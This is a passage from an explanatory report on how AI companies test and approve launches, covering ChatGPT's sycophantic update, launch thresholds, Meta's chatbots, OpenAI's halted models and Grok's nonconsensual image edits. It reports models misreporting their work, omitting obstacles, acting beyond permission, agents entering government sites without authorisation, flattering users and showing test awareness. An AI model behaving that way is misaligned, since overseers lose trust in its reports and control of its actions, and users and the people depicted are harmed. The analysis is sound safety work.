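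OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback works only if the company has an earlier version that it has checked for the same fault and is willing to give up later improvements.

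### Why users' approval hid the harm

A thumbs-up records whether someone likes a reply when they read it. A sycophantic model gives people replies they like, so it can do very well on this measure. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in training, which made approval an even weaker test, because the training could raise the model's approval ratings without improving its advice.

Return visits are misleading for a similar reason. ChatGPT convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Someone in that position may come back every day and stay for hours, and an A/B test that counts return visits would record this as a success. A short test would also end before anyone could see how the conversations affected that person.

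Some harms appear immediately but are too rare for a small test. If a rate changes from *p* to *q*, the number of observations needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise in approval from 50% to 51%, a company needs about 39,000 ratings in each group. To detect a rise in dangerous replies from 10 to 15 per 100,000, it needs about 785,000 replies in each group, 20 times as many, and an accurate way to recognise the dangerous ones. A test can therefore be large enough to prove that users like a new version and far too small to show that it is more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that A/B tests give only imprecise estimates of such replies, because the tests are small and the replies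 are extremely rare.

A small offline test could have revealed more than a large number of user ratings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses pairs of messages that describe the same quarrel, one from each side. The researchers count a pair as sycophantic if the model tells both people they are not at fault. Each person might well have given that reply a thumbs-up, and neither could have known what the model told the other.

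It is less certain that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the general claim that data about people's preferences cause sycophancy. Whatever the cause, an A/B test that measured only approval and use could not have distinguished a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

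In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let interested users try some updates early, and explain each update and its known limitations.

OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, but OpenAI did not say how common they had been before. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the tests score replies in the same way, they could miss the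 same kinds of flattery that the training score missed. After some users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said in a notice, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy".

The promise to block launches is harder to assess. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although the model did slightly worse than the October version of its predecessor on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. VentureBeat reported that in March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant despite worse offline results in categories including self-harm. OpenAI said that its online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

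These decisions were better founded than the one in April 2025, because the online tests looked for harmful replies as well as popular ones. Newer tests that simulate whole conversations gave mixed results rather than clearly bad ones. According to OpenAI, the mental health score fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.985, while the emotional reliance score rose from 0.952 to 0.992. Still, in March the company again gave more weight to a reassuring online result than to a worrying offline one, after admitting that such online results are imprecise. The best evidence that it has kept this promise would be an update it withheld because of the model's personality, but companies have little reason to publicise such decisions.

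OpenAI has partly kept its promise of early testing. It collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). But those partners were trying a model built for coding and research, so they may not have had the personal conversations in which sycophancy does the most damage.

OpenAI's release notes have become more informative. In February 2026, the company admitted that it had accidentally shortened one model's thinking time in January and had only just restored it. But although OpenAI had promised to explain limitations even for small updates, its notes on several updates to ChatGPT's style that year, including those in February and May, list improvements and no known limitations.

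Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Georgetown brief, whose authors include former chief technologists at US government agencies, found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April launch.

Independent tests show the problem persists across the industry. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in September 2026 on 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%. But in another 110 scenarios, where some validation was appropriate, the same instruction raised the model's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that tested only for sycophancy could easily make its chatbot too cold. Across the eight models, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a test of single replies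 would have missed nearly all of them.

### Watching after full release

Users' complaints exposed the April update within two days because the flattery was obvious. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people notice stock phrases such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". They also compare ChatGPT with other sources or its earlier versions, and test it on subjects they already know. These methods help people who are already suspicious. But in March 2025, one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI was a series of emails to Altman and other leaders from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person had. A team sorting messages into complaints and compliments could have counted these emails as compliments.

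Companies can also analyse conversations while limiting what employees read. For example, a model can label each conversation and remove identifying details, so analysts see only totals and summaries of large groups. This can reveal harm that nobody reports, but only if someone has decided to look for it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. The company now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. A privacy rule that hides very small groups of conversations will also hide rare harms.

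Incident reports give details that totals leave out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases show how serious the harm might be, but not how often it happens or whether ChatGPT caused it. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't account for all the cases. Reports like these often depend on a relative finding the conversation and contacting a journalist or lawyer, so they may arrive months late and leave out people who live alone.

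Outside researchers can find problems that a company has not tested for, as Koi did. But they often have to test a model through the developer interface, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* indicates that the model may be more or less sycophantic there than in the app. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that some researchers have obtained real conversations of people who suffered psychological harm, and found high rates of sycophantic messages in them. These logs were chosen because someone came to harm, so they cannot show how many other people received similar messages and were fine.

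All of these sources tend to miss bystanders, such as a girl whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her. She may not know that the picture exists or which product made it. An analysis of conversations might detect the request, but it would not show that the picture later spread around her school. Incident reports will include her only if her case becomes public, and researchers who test the tool with invented people will not find her.

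A company can learn about more harms by offering a report form that does not require an account, and by letting people submit a picture so that it can check whether its own tool made it. It can also ask organisations that see the consequences to contact it directly, which for the photo app might be schools. For the pharmacy, a poison centre would probably hear about a child's overdose before the company did, but it would know to contact the company only if its staff asked where the parent got the dosage.

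### The argument over learning by release

Developers often argue that they have to release a product to discover some of its harms. Anthropic wrote at the start of its browser pilot that internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o update that its evaluations "won't catch everything", and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. Some harms do depend on how people change their habits over months, or on what attackers invent in response to a product. Anthropic now uses attacks found in real use and by its testers to train later models.

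The objection is that the company learns about these dangers by exposing early users to them. The pharmacy's 5,000 tests found no dangerous answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, the eight-week stage with 5% of customers would produce about 336 dangerous answers. The company would learn something valuable, but a rollback would not help a child whose liver had already failed, and the customers who received those answers would not necessarily benefit from the safer version.

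GPT-4o is also a weak example of a harm that only a release could have revealed. Tests for sycophancy existed, OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong, and the company had already seen people become attached to chatbots. Around 2020, it supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *New York Times* that some harm to users had been foreseen.

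A company also learns little from a release unless it measures the harm. In spring 2025, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, but OpenAI was not searching their conversations for signs of distress. Doing so would have added little danger, since the people at risk were already exposed, and it could have alerted OpenAI sooner.

Withdrawing a feature can also become harder the longer it stays available. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. A company that waits months to be certain about a harm may have to take the product away from people who depend on it. This is a reason to stop a release at an early stage on weaker evidence than the company would require later.

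Learning by release is easiest to justify when tests before release, such as deployment simulation, cannot answer the question and the company can reverse the likely harm. It also helps if users know what they are testing. Anthropic's browser pilot met these conditions better than OpenAI's GPT-4o update, since the pilot was small and its users had volunteered after the company published the attack rates. OpenAI did not announce its update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

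Volunteers can accept risks only for themselves. A tester's inbox also contains other people's addresses, medical news and private plans. If an attacker had used the extension to steal a tester's email, those people would have lost their privacy too. Because they hadn't joined the pilot, Anthropic had to protect them by limiting what Claude could open and do.

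## Deciding whether to launch

Even a release to volunteers can harm people who never agreed to it, so before the first stage someone has to decide whether the feature is ready. Test results alone don't settle this. After 5,000 tests without a dangerous answer, the pharmacy's product team could call the assistant safe, while a pharmacist could object that the results don't rule out 120 dangerous answers a day. A company can avoid this argument in the last week before launch if it agrees beforehand on what results it will accept, which findings stop a release, and who has the final say.

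### Thresholds set in advance

A threshold is the worst test result that the company will accept. For example, the pharmacy might accept dangerous answers to at most 0.1% of questions about babies.

| Dangerous answers found | What the tests indicate, with 95% confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | The true rate is at most 0.3% | Unclear: test more |
| 0 in 3,000 | The true rate is at most 0.1% | Pass |
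| 2 in 3,000 | The true rate is at most 0.21% | Unclear: find the cause, then test again |
| 9 in 3,000 | The true rate is at least 0.16% | Fail |

People will argue about the third result. Two failures in 3,000 is a rate of 0.07%, which is below the threshold, but the true rate could be twice the threshold. A team in a hurry would still call this a pass, so the company needs a rule for unclear results. The safest rule is to delay the launch until tests rule out an unacceptable rate, which makes the people who want to launch responsible for supplying the evidence.

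The rule should also stop a team from retesting until it passes by chance. A feature whose true failure rate is just above 0.1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Ten attempts with new questions would give the team about a 40% chance of at least one clean result. After a failure, the team should have to change the feature before testing again, and it should have to report every attempt.

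For an update, a company can instead require the new version to be no worse than the old one. This is easier to agree on, because nobody has to say how many dangerous answers are acceptable. But it allows every fault the old version had to remain, and small increases in failures can add up. If the company tolerates a 5% rise in failures with each update, the failure rate could be 63% higher after ten updates. Comparing each update with one fixed earlier version prevents this.

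Companies can also set such conditions for earlier decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its large training runs until they met new safety and security requirements, and restarted them on 28 August.

### Findings that stop a release

Some findings should block a launch however rare they are. At the pharmacy, one answer telling a patient to take weekly methotrexate every day should stop the release until the team has found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix. Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should decide whether it works.

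A list of launch-blocking findings can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. Before the GPT-4o update, experienced testers at OpenAI felt that something was off, but the company had no rule for delaying a launch on that basis. One remedy is to let any reviewer pause a launch for a few days, without having to prove there is a fault, while someone investigates. A short pause is much less disruptive than a rollback, and the company will soon notice if a reviewer uses it too often.

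### Written acceptance of the remaining risk

Every feature that launches still carries some risk, and the person who approves it should sign a statement describing that risk. At the pharmacy, the approver might accept up to one dangerous answer a day on questions about babies and high-risk medicines. The statement would also record that children and older patients bear most of this risk, that a pharmacist will check a sample of answers every week, and that the approval expires after six months or when the model changes.

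The expected number of dangerous answers is the most useful part, because the company can compare it with the number found after launch. If pharmacists find more than expected, say five a day, the approval no longer applies, and the company doesn't have to debate whether five is too many.

Companies have a reason not to write down the harms they expect from a launch: a court may later read the document. A signed statement that the company expected a child to receive a wrong dose would look terrible in a lawsuit. But a company that writes nothing down still makes the same decision, and the people who made it may later disagree about what they knew.

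### Who should decide

Suppose a product manager will receive a $20,000 bonus for launching this quarter. Waiting until next quarter would cost the company $60,000 in revenue but would remove a 2% chance of an accident costing $5 million. The expected cost of the accident is $100,000, so the company should wait. But the manager does better by launching, since the accident will probably never happen, and if it does, the bonus may already have been paid. So nobody whose pay depends on the launch should make the decision.

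A safety officer can be biased toward refusing a launch, because people will blame the officer for an accident but are unlikely to complain about a useful feature they never saw. The company can limit this bias by requiring written reasons for a refusal, setting a deadline for the decision, and allowing the product team to appeal to a senior executive. An executive who overrules a refusal should personally sign the acceptance of risk.

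Every chief executive has a stake in launching products, so a company can't make the launch decision completely independent if it keeps that decision in-house. For the most dangerous features, it could give a veto to board members or an outside body, since an advisory council without a veto can only try to persuade the company.

### A chatbot that Meta did not launch

In June 2025, Meta received the results of red-teaming on an unreleased chatbot product. The product failed 66.8% of the tests about child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those about sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those about suicide and self-harm. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported that the results came out in court in February 2026, in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. Meta said these results were why it had not launched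 the product.

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University (NYU), discussed the tests as an expert witness. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, they showed that Meta's "AI chatbots" violated its content policies up to 67% of the time. A reader could easily take this to mean the chatbots teenagers were already using. If Meta's account is right, the tests are evidence of a danger the company found in time.

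The percentages also don't mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. If failures were 400 times rarer in real use, as they were for OpenAI's prompts about hate, about one reply in 600 would still have failed. Nobody knows the right ratio, but the product would be unfit for children at any plausible one.

This is a good example of testing before launch, but the decision was easy. Almost any threshold would have stopped a product with these scores, so it is little evidence of what Meta would do if a product failed 2% of such tests. In its statement, Meta also didn't say who made the decision or what result would have been good enough.

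### OpenAI's adult mode

The decision on OpenAI's "adult mode", which would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, was much less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature in October 2025 without warning his staff, hours after the company had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing. He also suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI planned to launch it in December, then moved the planned date to the first quarter of 2026.

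In January, OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed the company's plan for an erotic mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. Its members argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

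The company planned to keep minors out with software that estimates a user's age. At times, this software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it could have treated about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults. Only some of them would have started an erotic conversation.

| Share of minors taken for adults | Minors with access each week | If 10% of them used it | If 1% of them used it |
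|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

These estimates assume the software makes mistakes equally often with teenagers who want access and those who don't. Teenagers who want access may pretend to be older, so the real numbers could be higher. Even a 1% error rate, which would be a great improvement, could leave tens of thousands of minors having erotic conversations every week.

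Whether the feature passed would have depended on the choice of threshold. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million adult users at the time. If the software had recognised all of them as adults, the 12 million minors would have made up only about 1.5% of the accounts with access. The feature would then have passed a rule that minors may hold at most 2% of such accounts, but failed a rule that the software may admit at most 2% of minors. The product team would have had good reason to prefer the first rule, so a company should choose between them before it sees the results.

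In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without giving a new date. It said that it wanted to concentrate on other products first, that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay, and that it still planned to release the feature. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and that it had discussed dropping the project altogether.

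Safety problems had slowed the project. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) explains that when engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. It puts the error rate of the age-checking software at about 10%, which would give 10 million minors access. But some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". In the same week, the company closed its video app, Sora, and was turning towards business tools.

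OpenAI probably imposed the indefinite hold for business reasons. The council had given its warnings two months earlier, and they had not changed the plan at the time, whereas the company's priorities were changing that month. But the business and safety reasons are hard to separate, because users' emotional dependence was also a financial risk to the company. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among the main risks to its business.

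OpenAI did not name the conditions for bringing adult mode back, such as a maximum error rate for minors. This makes it harder to believe that safety decided the matter, because the feature could return when the company needs revenue. Altman's early announcement also made the decision harder. Once a chief executive has publicly promised a feature, reviewers who want to stop it have to ask for an embarrassing reversal. A company can avoid this by announcing features only after reviewing them.

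### The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the third case, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

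Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope 48% of the time without the live product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A decline from that level is easy to detect, which helps to explain why comparing the new model with the previous version worked so well here.

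OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the halt. Releasing a model with the same fault would have been very hard to defend. The safety findings are still real, but the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

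Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison is fair for a known fault, but every AI model fails sometimes, so the useful question is how often. Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not rely only on a company's voluntary process.

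OpenAI kept releasing other models. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day, starting with Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks. It nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on programming and professional work at a fifth of the price. In mid-November, seven weeks after the halt, OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2.

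The new model's reports of its work were still not fully honest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had stopped an earlier model partly because it misreported its work, but it released this one with a milder form of the same fault and added instructions in Codex that substantially reduced the omissions.

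That decision may well have been reasonable, since an omission about a missing file is usually less serious than entering a system without permission. But outsiders need to see the threshold, because without it they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same bar as GPT-6.1 or a lower one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, which is another reason for caution. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause of the problem in place.

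Some early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and declared tasks finished too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI believed that some of these testers had used the model without its last-minute improvements. If so, they had reviewed a slightly different model from the one customers received. The same can happen in a safety test, so an approval should name the exact version tested and lapse if the team changes it.

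### The allegation about Meta's companion chatbots

In the New Mexico lawsuit that revealed Meta's cancelled product, the state also alleged that the company had ignored warnings about its companion chatbots, which it released in early 2024. Reuters reported that, according to a court filing made public in January 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

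*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, from LexisNexis, describes objections from Meta's staff. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that creating under-18 romantic AI characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of AI companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

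According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Employees also wrote that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use.

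Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of choosing documents selectively. He said that even those documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. He is right about this, as a message from February 2024 reports both views. However, it mentions blocking explicit conversations only for "at least younger teens", so it is unclear whether the block would also cover older teens.

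Both accounts could be largely true. Zuckerberg may have accepted the staff's limits on explicit conversations and underage characters while rejecting parental controls. But the filing cites no message or memo that he wrote. The claim about parental controls is plausible but second-hand, since it depends on an employee repeating what other managers said he had decided. A signed acceptance of the remaining risk would have shown who made the decision, which warnings they had read and why they thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

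Later events confirmed some of the warnings. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In August, Reuters revealed company guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which Meta said had been a mistake. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes the company's reply that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, but this offers much less protection than being able to prevent the chats.

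A jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Neither sum shows who made the decision about the chatbots.

Meta had failure rates from its own tests for the product it cancelled, but for the companions, the filing describes staff giving their professional opinion, which an executive can more easily dismiss as excessive caution. A reviewer who expects resistance should try to test for the problem they are warning about. Fifty attempts to start a sexual conversation from a test account registered to a 14-year-old would have taken a day or two, and the result would have been harder to dismiss.

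### What stopping costs

Stopping a launch can also harm users. Suppose 0.1% of the pharmacy's customers would make a dangerous mistake if they worked out a dose without help, and the assistant would reduce this to 0.06%. With 200,000 questions a day, there would be 200 dangerous mistakes without the assistant and 120 with it, so each day of delay would lead to 80 more. A launch rule based only on the assistant's failures would therefore make customers less safe.

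But the pharmacy would have to show that people do worse without the assistant. Customers without it might read the leaflet or phone a pharmacist. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, people who used a model chose no better than people who relied on their usual methods. Companies tend to assume the benefit and measure only the harm, although one trial with a comparison group can measure both.

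When a company halts a launch, it usually loses mainly time. OpenAI went seven weeks without a new top model after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and had a cheaper new model ready. Its investors saw little value in adult mode. OpenAI lost fairly little by stopping either product, so these cases don't show whether a review can stop a product that a company's profits depend on.

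The penalty for launching has to be comparable to these costs. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, while Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The awards equal less than six days' profit, and investors seemed unconcerned. The $25 billion that Meta was told to pay in October over its privacy claims is about five months' profit, which an executive would find much harder to ignore.

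Product teams often argue that a rival will launch the same thing anyway. Let *H* be the harm that the feature would do, *d* the share of that harm falling on people who would otherwise use a rival's version, and *k* how harmful the rival's version is compared with the company's own. Stopping then prevents

*H* × (1 − *d* × *k*)

of harm. If half of them would switch to an equally harmful rival, stopping prevents half the harm. If the rival's version is twice as harmful, stopping prevents nothing, and with a worse rival it would backfire.

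The argument therefore holds in some markets, but a team has to estimate *d* rather than assume it is close to 1. Smaller and less closely watched companies already offer erotic chatbots, so some teenagers shut out of adult mode would have found one. But many of the 100 million minors on ChatGPT are there for homework or conversation and would never have searched for an erotic service. A new option in an app they already use exposes them much more than a website they have never heard of.

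### Why stopped launches are seldom published

A company that cancels a feature has little reason to announce it. Doing so would reveal its plans to competitors and might invite questions about how it came to build something so dangerous. The cases above became public in unusual ways. Meta's test results came out through New Mexico's lawsuit, Altman had already announced adult mode, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra.

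Harmful launches are much easier to see, because they have victims, some of whom go to journalists or lawyers. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how well review works. Suppose the staff at each of two companies propose 100 dangerous features.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by review | 80 | 20 |
| Launched | 20 | 80 |
| Launched, and publicly linked to harm | 15 | 15 |
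| Stopped, and publicly known | 2 | 2 |

Company A's reviewers are four times as effective as Company B's, but an outsider sees 15 failures and two successes at each company. Company B looks just as good because most of the harm it does goes unnoticed. Critics who count only scandals will underrate Company A, and people may overrate Company B if they trust a company's own examples.

It is hard to tell whether a company cancels too many features. If it cancels a harmless one, no accident happens, and the reviewers can take this as proof that they were right. Companies could check by continuing to test some cancelled features, at least until they know whether the finding that stopped the launch was real.

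Companies could correct much of the bias without describing any secret product. Each year, they could publish how many launches their reviewers recommended stopping, how many of those went ahead anyway, and who overruled the reviewers. The number that went ahead is the most informative, because a company can raise the number of recommended stops by proposing more bad ideas. An auditor would need to see the underlying decisions, since a company that wanted a low number could discourage reviewers from putting objections in writing.

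## Consumer features launched without an adequate review

Companies usually keep their reviews of new features private, so an outsider who suspects a careless launch can seldom prove that nobody checked. It is more practical to ask what review is known to have taken place, what warnings existed, whether a simple test would have exposed the harm, and what even a good review would have struggled to foresee. The answers differ considerably for Grok's image editing on X, an Instagram tool from Meta, and Microsoft's Recall.

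### Editing strangers' photos in public

In December 2025, xAI added Grok's image editing tools to X, the social network it owned. Anyone could reply to a photo, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. Users asked it to undress women, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and some made the same requests about photos of children.

An ordinary "nudification" app gives the picture privately to the user, who then has to decide whether to share it, but Grok published it on X immediately. The Guardian reported that users made these requests in replies to women's self-portraits, where the women and their followers were likely to see the results. Users also coached one another on what to type. Each public reply showed both the request and the resulting picture, so anyone could try the same words on another photo. According to *Why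 Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* (Salvaggio, 2026), people could also find the pictures by scrolling through Grok's profile.

On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the *New York Times* by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

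Leaving X would not have protected the women. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Riana Pfefferkorn points out that other people can post pictures of someone who has no account, or of that person's child.

### How many images there were

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because it posted them in public. Conger and colleagues did so, as did two campaign and research groups: AI Forensics, which published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

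| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from late December | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| *New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 at random, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |

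The *New York Times* used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Its total is lower than the Center's, partly because it chose a cautious estimate and counted only women, while the Center also included men and children. The Center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated from that to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

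The most quoted figure, more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate based on 101 pictures in that sample, each representing about 230 on X. Sampling error alone means the true total could easily be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000, and the count also depends on guessing people's ages from their appearance. The total would still be large after any reasonable correction.

The Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, as well as those of people in sexual positions. It classified the pictures only by what they showed, so its count can't be used to tell whether a real person had objected, and some users may have edited photos of themselves. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked instead at the requests, in a sample of about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed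 or added, The Guardian reported. The two samples measured different things, so that share can't be applied to the 3 million pictures, but it makes it hard to believe that most of them were harmless.

Two sources report an earlier figure differently. Salvaggio cites an analysis that found about 6,700 images an hour, while Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 in 24 hours. The hourly figure fits the later counts much better, including the Center's total, which works out to over 11,000 an hour.

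### The warnings inside X and xAI

It is not publicly known whether xAI reviewed the editing tools before adding them to X. Most of the evidence comes from former employees who spoke to the *Washington Post*. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two people who said X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. Two people also said that the safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

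From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. There was also a public warning in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok complying with requests to edit photos of real women got more than 27 million views.

Reports differ on the size of xAI's safety team. Siddiqui and colleagues put it at two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business, citing The Information, says the team had about six people late that year and has shrunk since. Both could be right if the team grew during the autumn. In early December, just as the tools were arriving on X, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

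Even a team of fifty could not have looked at 4.4 million pictures in nine days. A larger team would have helped earlier, by testing the feature and building filters. X's existing filters were poorly suited to newly generated pictures because they mostly caught child sexual abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal ones. A picture that Grok had just made could not be in that database.

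The company also had a reason to welcome what was happening, because Musk had been championing "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. The feature would have passed an A/B test that measured only use.

### A test with five photographs

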